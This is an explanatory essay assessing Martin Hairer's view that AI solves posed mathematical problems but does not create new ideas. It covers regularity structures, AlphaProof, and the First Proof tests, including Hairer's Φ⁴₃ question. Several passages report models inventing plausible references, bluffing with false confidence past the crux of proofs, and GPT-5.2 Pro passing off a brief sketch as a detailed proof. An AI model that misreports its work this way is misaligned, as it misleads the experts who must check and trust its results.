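# Martin Hairer on whether AI can do creative research mathematics

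## Hairer's mathematics and the AI systems under discussion

Martin Hairer is an Austrian-British mathematician who works on probability theory, particularly equations with random terms. In 2014 he won the Fields Medal, which many regard as the highest honour in mathematics. In interviews since 2025, including Nazarbayev University's *Martin Hairer at ISAAC 2025*, he has argued that artificial intelligence can solve problems that people give it but does not create new mathematical ideas. AI systems went from school competition problems to open research questions in about two years, so his claim is still open to question. Judging it requires some understanding of what a new mathematical theory looks like and how the AI systems work.

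The Simons Foundation's *Martin Hairer, Ph.D* lists him as currently holding posts at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne and Imperial College London. Hairer earned a doctorate in physics at Geneva and was a professor at Warwick when he won the Fields Medal in 2014. The citation in the International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medallists 2014 awardees with brief citations* singles out his creation of a theory of "regularity structures". The theory is a convenient example of mathematical invention, though Hairer may not have it in mind when he talks about AI.

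### The equations that made no sense

A stochastic partial differential equation (SPDE) describes how a quantity spread over space changes with time while random noise disturbs it. The best-known example is the KPZ equation, which the physicists Kardar, Parisi and Zhang proposed in 1986 for growing surfaces. Chalkdust's *In conversation with Martin Hairer* pictures it with a sheet of paper burning from the bottom edge. From far away the burnt edge climbs predictably; from close up it looks random and jagged. With the physical constants set to one, the equation is

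∂ₜh = ∂ₓ²h + (∂ₓh)² + ξ

where h is the height of the edge at position x and time t. The first term on the right smooths out bumps. The second speeds up growth where the edge is steep, and ξ is white noise, a random push that is independent at every point and every instant.

The squared slope is hard to define. At any fixed time the solution is as rough as Brownian motion, the path of a particle under random knocks, which is continuous but has no slope anywhere. So ∂ₓh is a distribution rather than an ordinary function. A distribution has averages over small regions but no value at a single point, and there is no general way to multiply two of them.

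Analysts measure roughness with an exponent, which is lower for rougher objects. Hairer (2014), in *Singular stochastic PDEs*, gives the sharp rule that, without further information about two objects, their product has a clear meaning only if their exponents add up to more than zero. The slope in the KPZ equation has an exponent just below −1/2, so squaring it gives a sum just below −1, which fails this condition. Simply smoothing the noise a little, solving the equation and then removing the smoothing does not help, because the solutions diverge.

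Physicists had long gotten good predictions from such equations anyway, but Hairer wanted to know what the solutions were. "Mathematicians like to actually know what the objects are," he told Quanta Magazine (*In Noisy Equations, One Who Heard Music*, 2014).

### What existed before

In the 1940s, Kiyosi Itô had dealt with noise in ordinary differential equations, where the unknown depends only on time. The Cole–Hopf transform turns the KPZ equation into a different equation that older theory could handle. But it doesn't give the original equation a meaning of its own, and it fails for more general equations of the same type.

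The nearest ancestor of Hairer's theory is the theory of rough paths, which Terry Lyons founded and Massimiliano Gubinelli developed further. Hairer (2014), in *Introduction to Regularity Structures*, sets out its main idea. Take an equation dY = f(Y) dX in which a very rough path X drives the unknown Y. Over a short time, Y should look like a scaled copy of X:

Yₜ ≈ Yₛ + f(Yₛ)(Xₜ − Xₛ)

Only the integral of X against itself is still undefined. In rough path theory, mathematicians choose values for that integral that satisfy a consistency rule, then use them to define the integrals of Y that the equation needs.

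In 2011 Hairer used rough paths to give the KPZ equation a direct meaning, and worked out the core of the argument in less than a fortnight, according to Quanta Magazine. The method had a built-in limit, though. It relies on increments such as Xₜ − Xₛ, which make sense along a line, and for SPDEs it worked only with one dimension of space. Out of its reach was, for instance, an equation from quantum field theory in three dimensions, the dynamical Φ⁴ model. (The associated probability distribution, the Φ⁴₃ measure, later supplied Hairer's question for First Proof, a 2026 test of AI on unpublished research problems.)

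### Regularity structures

The new theory starts from the Taylor expansion taught in calculus, which approximates a smooth function near a point s by a constant, plus a multiple of (t − s), plus a multiple of (t − s)², and so on. Hairer writes that polynomials are "a terrible way" of approximating the solutions of singular SPDEs. In *A theory of regularity structures*, Hairer (2013) keeps the form of the expansion but replaces the powers of (t − s) with objects built from the noise.

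At first these objects are only symbols. Ξ stands for the noise. 𝓘 stands for feeding something into the plain heat equation and taking the output, and D for taking the slope. One may also multiply symbols together. Each symbol has a degree, which records how fast the object shrinks as one zooms in on a point; a negative degree means that it grows. The bookkeeping is simple: 𝓘 adds 2 to the degree, D subtracts 1, and degrees add under multiplication. For the KPZ equation the first few symbols are these:

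| Symbol | What it represents | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Ξ | the noise | just below −3/2 |
| 𝓘(Ξ) | first approximation to the height h | just below 1/2 |
| D𝓘(Ξ) | slope of that approximation | just below −1/2 |
| (D𝓘(Ξ))² | square of that slope | just below −1 |
| 𝓘((D𝓘(Ξ))²) | next correction to h | just below 1 |

The corrections to h increase in degree, so a finite list of symbols is enough for any required accuracy. This works for the KPZ equation in one spatial dimension but not in two.

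Formally, a regularity structure consists of a set A of degrees, bounded below and without accumulation points; a vector space T of symbols sorted by degree; and a group G of maps that turn an expansion around one point into an expansion around another. These maps may change a symbol only by adding terms of lower degree. Ordinary polynomials behave the same way. For example, rewriting x² around the point a gives (x − a)² plus lower powers of (x − a).

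A "model" translates the symbols back into actual objects by assigning each one a function or distribution at each point. The central result, the reconstruction theorem, is that if the expansions at neighbouring points agree closely enough, exactly one distribution matches all of them. One can then solve the equation among the symbols, where multiplication causes no problems, and translate the answer back.

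What remains is to decide what the forbidden products in the dictionary mean, and here renormalisation comes in. Smooth the noise on a small scale ε, so that every product is an ordinary one. As ε shrinks, some of the products blow up. The remedy is to subtract a constant from the equation that blows up at the same rate:

∂ₜh = ∂ₓ²h + (∂ₓh)² − C(ε) + ξ(ε)

Here ξ(ε) is the smoothed noise, and C(ε) grows like 1/ε. With the right choice of C(ε), the solutions converge to a limit that does not depend on how the noise was smoothed. Chalkdust calls this "subtracting infinity from infinity". The KPZ calculation also produces two constants that grow like the logarithm of ε, but they happen to cancel. In the three-dimensional Φ⁴ model, a logarithmic term remains, and the standard older method of subtraction cannot remove it.

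Arbitrary subtractions would break the rules for moving an expansion from one point to another. Hairer notes that it was unclear in advance whether any useful subtractions would respect those rules. A large part of the work was showing that enough of them do.

Hairer's theory of regularity structures both recombines known ideas and introduces new ones, which makes it an awkward case for anyone who wants to separate the two. Taylor expansions are centuries old, physicists had been renormalising for decades, and Hairer presents the theory as a generalisation of rough paths. The decisive idea, in October 2011, came from wavelets, the short oscillations that engineers use to compress sound and images, which Hairer knew from writing audio software. Gubinelli and colleagues developed another approach at the same time, which covers some of the same equations with existing tools. But the definition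 of a regularity structure and the reconstruction theorem were new, and Quanta Magazine reports that no one reasonably expected a general theory of SPDEs.

A second complication is that the convergence result for the Φ⁴ model can be stated without the new vocabulary. An analyst could have conjectured decades earlier that some choice of C(ε) makes the solutions converge, but the proof required new objects.

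The theory's standing also took time to become clear. In 2014 Jeremy Quastel of the University of Toronto worried that the theory might be too difficult to have the impact it deserved. Other mathematicians have since separated out parts of it and reused them. For example, *Five lectures on regularity structures and SPDEs* (2025) lists work by Caravenna and Zambotti that proves the reconstruction theorem without regularity structures. *Dynamic scaling of growing interfaces* (2025), a physics work, compares Hairer's achievement for SPDEs to Itô's for stochastic ordinary differential equations.

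### How a large language model learns

Most of the AI systems in this debate are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. An LLM is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It is trained in two main stages.

In the first, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, cut into words and pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training procedure then nudges the adjustable numbers so that the piece that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Repeating this over trillions of pieces produces a network that can continue almost any text plausibly, including a mathematical proof. But because the network is trained to produce likely text, its proofs can look plausible and still be wrong.

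The second stage usually begins with examples of instructions and good answers, and goes on to reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets a score, which may come from a comparison with a known answer, a program that checks proofs, or the ratings of people or another model. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This matters for Hairer's argument because reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, can reward a proof that appears in no text the model has seen.

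Reinforcement learning needs a score, however, and creative work is harder to score than a proof, which can be rewarded as soon as it is shown to be correct. In *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, Chen and Jiang (2026) make this their main technical objection to training a model to be creative. A construction that is new to the model may be familiar to every specialist. Its importance may also take decades to show, as happened with Riemann's way of measuring curved spaces, and by then no training run can use the information.

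### Lean and AlphaProof

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, gives the clearest score for a proof. *OptProver* (2026) explains that a small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks every step of inference. Users rarely write out all the logic. They give commands called tactics, which turn the current goal into simpler ones until nothing is left to prove. They also use Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that the Lean community maintains.

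AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, combines Lean with reinforcement learning. The company announced it in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how it works. People have written few proofs in Lean, so the developers first needed practice material. They trained a language model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical English into Lean and ran it on about a million problems, which produced some 80 million formal statements, according to Chen and Jiang. A poor translation does little harm, because the system can still practice by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

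A second network then attempts the statements. It proposes steps, Lean checks them, and a search procedure taken from AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, explores the promising branches. The network trains on each complete proof or disproof the search finds, so it improves and can take on harder statements. For a hard contest problem, AlphaProof repeats this loop during the attempt, generating variations of the problem and training on them until it finds a full solution. According to Chen and Jiang, one problem can take several days of computation on a specialised AI chip, and the original training took tens of thousands of such days.

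Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Together they solved four of the six problems and earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

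People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Still, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who helped to mark the solutions, was struck that the program could find a "non-obvious construction", and said this was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. Progress since then has been fast. By April 2026, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), one system had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, two had solved all twelve problems in that year's Putnam competition for undergraduates, and AI systems had written Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

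Chen and Jiang say that Olympiad problems belong to a "closed world", in which Mathlib already contains the necessary concepts. They are posed problems, meaning precisely stated questions whose concepts already exist and which lack only an answer and its proof. Theory-building means choosing the questions, making new definitions and developing a framework for answering those questions, as Hairer did when he worked out what it means to solve a singular SPDE.

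## Hairer's argument that AI solves problems but does not create ideas

Hairer has given his view on AI and creativity in short answers in two interviews and in a paper he wrote with ten other mathematicians, but he has not published a full argument. He gave the first interview in 2025 at a congress of the International Society for Analysis, its Applications and Computation (ISAAC) in Astana, Kazakhstan. The New York Times ran the second, a joint interview with three of his co-authors, on 7 February 2026, and The Star reprinted it as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*.

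Hairer's published comments are more limited than some descriptions of them suggest. EPFL's *Professor Martin Hairer on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematical Research* (2026), from the research centre that Hairer directs, presents the New York Times piece as a wide-ranging conversation about, among other things, the enduring role of human creativity. Hairer's part in the printed piece is a reply to a student and two short answers. He is not hostile to the technology, and *Martin Hairer's homepage* lists "AI4Math" among his professional interests.

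His claim also changed between the interviews. In Astana the interviewer asked why AI doesn't create new ideas, so the question already contained the claim, and Hairer answered with a general statement about how AI works. In 2026 he spoke only of what he had seen so far, and added that LLMs were now quite good at solving "made-up problems". He probably meant the contest and benchmark questions that people write to test AI, not research questions. In the same week, he and his co-authors wrote that it was not yet clear how well AI could answer research questions without an expert's help.

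### Plausible answers and invented references

In Astana, Hairer said that AI takes its knowledge from the internet and looks for the most plausible answer given that data. He gave the example of asking it who had worked on a famous problem. It returns a list of references, one of which does not exist, but "it will all look plausible", he told Nazarbayev University.

This is a fair description of text prediction. References follow a predictable pattern of surnames, title, journal and year, so a model can complete it whether or not the article exists.

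However, the model did produce something new in this example, since an invented reference is not in the training data. The problem is that the reference is false. A system that can write plausible references to nonexistent articles might also write plausible new proofs, but it would then need some way to tell which ones are correct.

Lean checks proofs, and AlphaProof learns from the result. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by AlphaProof's developers, makes a complaint close to Hairer's, that AI systems often rely on human data and typically lack the formal verification that would guarantee correct answers. LLMs are also trained with reinforcement learning, so "the most plausible answer" describes only the first stage of their training.

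*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which Hairer co-wrote, acknowledges this second kind of training. It discusses FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Each answer is a whole number or a formula. The paper points out that a computer can therefore grade the answers, and that this makes the problems suitable for reinforcement learning.

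The argument is stronger for definitions than for proofs. Lean can confirm that a definition makes sense, but not that it is worth having. If the definition of a regularity structure no longer required the maps in the group to add only terms of lower degree, Lean would still accept it, even if no useful theorem followed. Lauren Williams of Harvard, another First Proof author, said in the New York Times interview that a model's performance would be much harder to evaluate if the team asked it for a big question or a framework.

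Confirming a correct idea can take decades or even millennia, according to the description of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* (2026), an interview with another Fields medallist about how Kepler found the laws of planetary motion. In the meantime, the better theory may make worse predictions. A training process that rewarded accurate predictions would then push a model away from the right idea. Chen and Jiang's example of Riemann's geometry shows the same difficulty in pure mathematics.

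Still, a new framework can earn a reward indirectly, by making it possible to solve a problem that someone has already posed. For the convergence result for the three-dimensional Φ⁴ model, for example, reinforcement learning would favour any attempt that introduced the necessary new objects and completed the proof. But the reward comes only at the end, after the system has built most of a theory without any sign that its approach will work. People face this problem too, and they rely partly on the judgement of other mathematicians, which developers can also collect and use in training. So the lack of an automatic check is a good reason to expect AI to learn theory-building later than proving, but not a reason to think that it can't learn it.

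### No example of a new idea

A few weeks before the New York Times interview, a high school student who wanted to become a mathematician emailed Hairer. The student feared that AI models would "sooner rather than later" make mathematicians useless, and asked whether mathematics would lose some of its magic if a machine were much better at solving problems. Hairer replied that the same worry applied to many fields, but that "mathematics is actually quite 'safe'". He explained that he had not seen "any plausible example" of an LLM producing a genuinely new idea or concept.

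This is one expert's experience, and it deserves some weight. Hairer knows his field well and would probably have heard if LLMs had been supplying it with useful new concepts by early 2026. But the lack of examples is weaker evidence if nobody had looked hard for them.

First Proof was unlikely to show a model creating a new concept. The team asked only well-specified questions whose known proofs ran to about five pages or less, and the paper leaves aside new definitions and theories. A model might have introduced a new concept on the way to a short proof, but the questions did not require one. Hairer's observation must therefore rest on his wider experience with LLMs, which he did not describe.

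He also gave no test for what counts as "genuinely new". His co-author Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford came closer to giving one in the same interview. Abouzaid said that after someone solves a problem, mathematicians tend to judge the importance of the work by the questions it raises. They can even be disappointed when a conjecture turns out one way rather than the other, because that answer leaves nothing more to investigate. By this standard, a new idea is one that opens up new questions. The test is sensible but takes time to apply, so no idea that an LLM produced in January 2026 could have passed it by February.

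Hairer's public position changed soon after he made this observation. On 11 September 2026, he and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026) recounts in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that it came three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The signatories write that LLMs can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". They also warn that "AI-conceived ideas" will never come fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

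This is one phrase in a joint text that 25 people agreed on within about a week, so it is weak evidence of Hairer's own view. He may still hold that no LLM has had an idea of the kind he meant. But the phrase is hard to reconcile with the flat 2025 statement that AI "does not create new ideas", so the date matters when quoting it.

### Understanding and the choice of questions

When asked in Astana whether AI would solve most of this century's scientific problems, Hairer said he didn't really believe so. He called AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, "absolutely fantastic work", but said that it "doesn't provide real understanding". On self-driving cars, he said that Tesla had been promising full autonomy "next year" for ten years, and that a system may work 99.99% of the time without anyone knowing why. People put their lives in the hands of such a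 system, he said, and mathematicians are unhappy with that because they want to understand things.

Hairer thinks understanding includes being able to explain. "What's the point if you can't explain it?" he asked about mathematics in the same interview. He applies the same principle in his teaching. He doesn't mind if students use AI during the course, but they then have to discuss the material with him in an oral exam without it.

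Hairer's argument contains two claims. The first is that mathematics aims at understanding. No finding about what AI can do will refute this, because it is a claim about the purpose of mathematical results. The second is that AI's results don't bring understanding. This is a factual claim, and it could be true of some results but not others.

The comparison with AlphaFold and cars fits mathematics only in part. AlphaFold's predictions come without reasons that a biologist could follow, whereas a proof consists of reasons, and anyone with the training and patience can check each step even if nobody knows how the network found it. But a reader may still not understand why the steps work together, or which of them would help with another problem.

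That happened with the Navier–Stokes proof. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians thought the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford, who also signed the declaration, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans".

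Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that such complaints will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians went from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and later to computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen writes that it may take a "village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI produces, and that this isn't necessarily a flaw.

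Nguyen is right that two weeks of difficulty proves little. Regularity structures also looked forbidding in 2014, and other mathematicians later simplified parts of the theory. But people wrote the classification, so readers could ask an author what an argument was meant to achieve. The length of AI systems' proofs matters less here than whether the systems can explain well what their own arguments are meant to achieve.

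Hairer also argued that formulating a problem is often the hard part. He said in Astana that it is extremely hard to know "how to even ask a mathematical question". A mathematical question has to be precise, but most everyday concepts have a grey area where they only partly apply. For example, he said that mathematics can predict what a crowd is likely to do, but no equation can predict whether a particular person will fall in love.

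The First Proof paper develops this point by dividing research into three parts. Mathematicians choose the questions that will guide a field, develop theories for approaching them, including new definitions and frameworks, and then find and prove the answers. Abouzaid and colleagues write that most of the important parts of modern research are working out the question and building a framework for it, contrary to the popular picture of people attacking old, well-specified problems such as Fermat's Last Theorem. Williams compared the three parts to choosing a big scientific question, designing an experiment and carrying it out. The team tested only the last part, finding answers, because it is the easiest to measure.

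Their example is the Poincaré conjecture. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked, in effect, whether a finite three-dimensional space without an edge can always be stretched and bent into a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman proved that it can. The authors call the proof a stunning achievement, but stress that two other people made it possible.

William Thurston supplied a new way of thinking about such spaces. He proposed that one can cut any of them into pieces, each of which has one of eight standard geometries. Poincaré's question then became a special case of a much larger picture. Richard Hamilton supplied a way to change a space gradually until its geometry shows. His equation, the Ricci flow, is

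∂ₜg = −2 Ric(g)

where g is the rule for measuring distances in the space and Ric(g) measures how the space curves. The flow shrinks regions that curve like a sphere and expands regions that curve the opposite way, and it tends to even out the curvature much as heat spreads through metal. Sometimes, though, part of the space pinches off before the process is complete. Perelman worked out how to control these pinches, cut them away and carry on.

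The example supports the authors' point that the final proof is only part of the work. A test that gave an AI system Thurston's picture and Hamilton's equation and asked for the remaining proof would miss much of what made the solution possible.

But the example also makes it harder to separate solving problems from creating ideas. Poincaré posed the problem, but mathematicians needed a new theory to solve it. Perelman himself introduced new quantities to track the flow, including one he called entropy. An AI system that solved such a problem without an existing framework would have to build at least part of one. The First Proof team avoided this complication by choosing questions whose frameworks mathematicians already understood. So even if AI only solves problems that people pose, it could still have new ideas, depending on which problems it solves.

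### Confident answers that skip the crux

Hairer's complaints in the New York Times interview were mostly about trust. He said the models gave too much detail on easy steps and very little at the crux of the argument. He compared some answers to a paper by a bad undergraduate who knows the starting point and the goal but not how to get from one to the other, and who wanders about before writing "and therefore" and hoping that the conclusion follows.

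His co-authors had seen other failures. On Williams's question, one model looped endlessly, presenting a final solution, finding a problem and starting again. Another response answered a closely related but different question. Tamara Kolda, who runs the consultancy MathSci.ai, found that a model ignored key information in her question and contradicted itself, so she rewrote the question with more explicit instructions.

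This is the best evidence in either interview for Hairer's account of AI as a producer of plausible text. A model can imitate the easy steps of a proof because many textbooks contain them, but it has no examples of the crux of an unpublished proof, so there it has to reproduce the style of a proof without the content. The evidence is limited, however, because the team gave each system only one attempt in the preliminary tests and expected that they could get better answers by going back and forth with it.

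Hairer said that LLMs "display absolute confidence", and that it takes the reader so much effort to find out whether an answer is right that he finds it "intellectually painful". He compared it to dealing with a graduate student who might be strong or might just be good at bluffing. Above all, he wanted an AI model he could trust.

A proof in Lean is an improvement here because the reader no longer has to judge the model's confidence. Someone still has to check that the formal statement and its definitions mean what the mathematician intended, but that is usually much less work than checking a long proof. However, Lean doesn't help a reader find the crux. A formal proof spells out the easy and hard steps in equal detail, which is close to the opposite of what Hairer wanted.

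Trust also has little to do with creativity, since an unreliable model can produce a good idea among many bad ones and a perfectly reliable model might never produce one.

### Does it follow that mathematics is "safe"?

The student had worried that mathematicians would become useless and that mathematics would lose its magic. Hairer's view of understanding is a good answer to the worry about magic. If the point of mathematics is to understand something, a machine's proof doesn't remove the reason for learning it, any more than another person's proof does. But his view leaves open whether universities will keep paying as many people to do research.

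On that question his other arguments are less reassuring. Reinforcement learning already takes LLMs beyond the description of them as machines for plausible answers, so that description does not set a permanent limit. Errors and bluffing protect mathematicians' work only until developers reduce them. The absence of new ideas was an observation about February 2026, but a student still at school would probably not start a research career until the 2030s. To make a forecast from that observation, Hairer would have needed a reason to think the absence would last.

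According to The Star, Hairer and his co-authors also hoped that First Proof would counter the hype about AI "solving" mathematics, which they feared might scare away students and deter funders. This concern is a good reason to encourage a worried teenager, but it doesn't make the forecast more reliable.

Even if AI never builds a theory, it could harm the profession. Mathematicians learn to ask good questions partly by answering smaller ones. According to the September declaration, its signatories often give students problems mainly to develop their skills. If AI can solve those problems immediately, fewer students may get the practice that would later let them choose questions and build frameworks.

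Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Hairer's. He won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced the same day that he would join OpenAI's safety team. Huxiu's *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026) reports that he had stopped taking doctoral students because the profession might cease to exist. Two months before the award, he had helped check an AI disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős that used an approach he had once tried and dropped because it took too long. Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reports that his decision to leave mathematical research drew harsh criticism. His decision doesn't show that he is right, but he had seen the newer systems up close, and Hairer's reply to the student predates them.

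In February, Hairer had argued that mathematics was safe because of what LLMs had not yet done. By September, he had signed a much less reassuring declaration, which describes "a general threat to intellectual work". The declaration also acknowledges that AI could speed up genuine mathematical understanding, and says that whether the changes help or harm the field will depend largely on the people who control the technology.

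## The First Proof tests and Hairer's own question

Hairer's remarks about AI rest mostly on his own experience, but he also helped to set a public test called First Proof. It began with a meeting in December 2025, and on 5 February 2026 its eleven authors released ten questions from their own unpublished research. Each question's author already had a proof of about five pages or less. The team posted encrypted answers and revealed them on 13 February, so anyone had about a week to try an AI system on the questions.

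Unpublished questions matter because AI systems now search the literature so well that it is hard to tell whether they have solved a problem or found its solution. Most of the ten questions were lemmas, or intermediate results, from longer papers. Abouzaid and colleagues tried about twenty questions on AI systems before choosing the ten, partly to see the limits of the systems' abilities. Since all ten were posed problems, no score could have refuted Hairer's view that LLMs don't produce new concepts, or done much to support it.

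On 4 and 5 February, the team gave the questions to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, using one prompt that allowed web searches and another that discouraged them. The best answers to two of the ten questions were essentially correct, but neither question was Hairer's.

### Telling two distributions apart

Hairer asked about the Φ⁴₃ measure, the probability distribution over rough random fields that comes from quantum field theory. He wanted to know whether adding a fixed smooth function ψ, not identically zero, to a random field with this distribution gives an equivalent distribution. Two distributions are equivalent if they assign probability zero to the same events. At the opposite extreme, they are mutually singular if some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. In that case, a single sample, examined in enough detail, is enough to tell which distribution it came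 from.

An easier version of the question uses an infinite list of independent standard normal variables x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and shifts each xₖ by a fixed number hₖ. To detect the shift from the first n variables, add them up with the shifts as weights:

Tₙ = h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … + hₙxₙ

Let Sₙ be the sum of the squares h₁² + … + hₙ². Tₙ has mean 0 without the shift and mean Sₙ with it. Its standard deviation is √Sₙ either way, so the two means are √Sₙ standard deviations apart. If Sₙ grows without limit, we can tell with certainty from the full list whether the shift is present. If Sₙ stays bounded, some doubt always remains, and the distributions are equivalent.

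For hₖ = 1/k, the sum of squares approaches π²/6, or about 1.64, so the means never get more than 1.3 standard deviations apart. For hₖ = 1/√k, the sum grows like the logarithm of n. With a million variables, the means are only about 3.8 standard deviations apart, but the gap grows without bound, and the distributions are mutually singular in the limit of infinitely many variables.

The Gaussian free field, the simplest random field of this kind, behaves like the list because it is a sum of waves with independent normal amplitudes. A smooth function contains so little of the high-frequency waves that the corresponding sum is always finite, and shifting the field by a smooth function therefore gives an equivalent distribution.

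The Φ⁴₃ measure includes an interaction, so its waves are not independent and the simple criterion no longer applies. In two dimensions, the interacting measure is still equivalent to the free field. In three dimensions, the two are mutually singular, a fact that goes back to an observation by James Glimm in 1968. This doesn't settle how a smooth shift affects the interacting measure. In their joint solution, Hairer and Jacopo Peroni explain that three is exactly the borderline dimension for shifts, and the question is which side it falls on. They conclude that the original and shifted measures are always mutually singular.

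### A tempting argument with two gaps

There is a quick argument for the right answer. One can pretend that the measure has a density proportional to

exp(−∫ (½|∇Φ|² + ¼Φ⁴ − ½CΦ²) dx)

where Φ is the field and C = 3c₁ − 9c₂. Both constants are infinite: c₁ is the average of Φ² under the free field, and c₂ is a further correction that diverges only logarithmically. Now write the same formula for the shifted field and divide one by the other. Subtracting c₁ makes Φ² manageable, but a multiple of c₂ times the integral of ψ² remains. The ratio of the densities therefore diverges, which suggests that the measures are mutually singular.

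Hairer and Peroni point out that the ratio also contains the expression Φ³ − CΦ, which doesn't define a random distribution. If it did, its values at two points x and y would have a covariance of about 1/|x − y|³, and the integral of that function is infinite in three dimensions.

The other problem is that a formula for a density can diverge while the distributions converge. Their example is a density on the interval from 0 to 1 proportional to exp(−n cos(nx)). As n grows, the density's spikes get taller but also closer together. The distribution approaches the uniform one, even though the logarithm of the density has no limit.

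### The proof by Hairer and Peroni

The proof in the appendix to *First Proof* doesn't use densities. Instead, it constructs a test, much like Tₙ in the easier version. Take a sample u, keep only its waves up to frequency N, and call the result u_N. Then compute

Q_N = u_N³ − 3c_N u_N + 9d_N u_N

where c_N and d_N are finite versions of c₁ and c₂ for the truncated field. This is the troublesome expression Φ³ − CΦ again, cut off at frequency N. It still has no limit, but the proof needs only its rate of growth.

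Next, average Q_N over space with ψ as the weight, and divide by (log N)^γ, where γ is a number between ½ and 1. What happens as N grows depends on the sample:

- If u comes from the original measure, the random fluctuations grow no faster than about √(log N). Since γ is greater than ½, the result tends to zero.
- If ψ has been added, the average gains the extra term 9d_N ∫ψ², and d_N grows at least as fast as log N. Since γ is less than 1, the result tends to infinity.

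The shift also creates other new terms, but they stay finite and the division removes them. The growth rates are the same as in the easier version with hₖ = 1/√k, where the signal grows like log n and the noise like √(log n).

The first case requires most of the work. Hairer and Peroni split the field into a Gaussian part and two smoother corrections. Multiplying the corrections by the square of the Gaussian part produces logarithmic infinities, and the term 9d_N u_N cancels them.

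The proof relies heavily on a 2024 preprint by Hairer, Kusuoka and Nagoji, which contains lemmas closely resembling the proof's two technical ones, so a model that could search the literature had access to most of the ingredients. The remaining work was to find a suitable test quantity and control it, which didn't require inventing a theory.

### How the models failed

Hairer had posted a very short sketch of a proof on his homepage. GPT-5.2 Pro found the sketch and cited it as a detailed proof of the result, although its instructions were to meet the standards of the mathematical literature. The sketch also weakens, for this question, the team's statement that the answers had never appeared on the internet.

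In other attempts, the model wrongly assumed that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field. From this it validly deduced the false conclusion that a smooth shift gives an equivalent measure. The assumption holds in two dimensions, so it is the sort of plausible mistake that Hairer had described in Astana. But neither failure is much evidence about creativity, because neither answer reached the point where a new idea might have helped. One borrowed its conclusion, and the other began from an error that a standard reference would have corrected.

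Question 10, from Tamara Kolda, went very differently. It concerned a large system of linear equations that arises in fitting a model to a multi-dimensional table with missing entries. Solving the system directly takes a number of steps proportional to n³r³, where n is the size of one side of the table and r measures the complexity of the model. Kolda asked for a faster method that improves an approximate solution step by step, and an analysis of how much computation it requires.

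The best AI answer was correct and needed less computation than Kolda's own solution. She wrote that it contained an insight she had not yet seen, though it was obvious in hindsight. She then searched for it and found the main idea in an earlier paper, which the AI had not cited. She still planned to use parts of the answer in her own work.

This is useful evidence because Kolda checked where the idea came from. An AI answer that surprises an expert may be new, or it may come from a paper the expert hasn't read. The same caution applies to Hairer's observation, because an LLM can give a mathematician a useful idea that is new to them but already known in mathematics.

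### The first batch after its release

AI did much better in the public week than in the team's preliminary tests. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's entry, a research agent built on Gemini 3 Deep Think. They ran two versions of it and counted the better answer to each question. Most of the experts they consulted judged six answers correct (questions 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10). The experts were unanimous on all of these except question 8, where five of seven accepted the proof and the other two thought it lacked detail.

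AI had therefore solved at least six of the ten questions. One of them, question 7, had appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book by Shmuel Weinberger, who later solved it with two colleagues and supplied it to First Proof. Neither version of Aletheia returned a solution to Hairer's question or to questions 3, 4 or 6. The developers had designed the agent to withhold answers it could not verify, which at least addresses Hairer's complaint about bluffing. But each version still gave at least one answer that the experts did not accept.

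It was harder to establish how much people had helped. According to the project's website, an AI system should not rely on a person for any mathematical idea or to isolate the core of the problem. OpenAI said it had run its model with "limited human supervision" and had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked fruitful. The blog post *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls this strictly against the rules. The organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules in this round.

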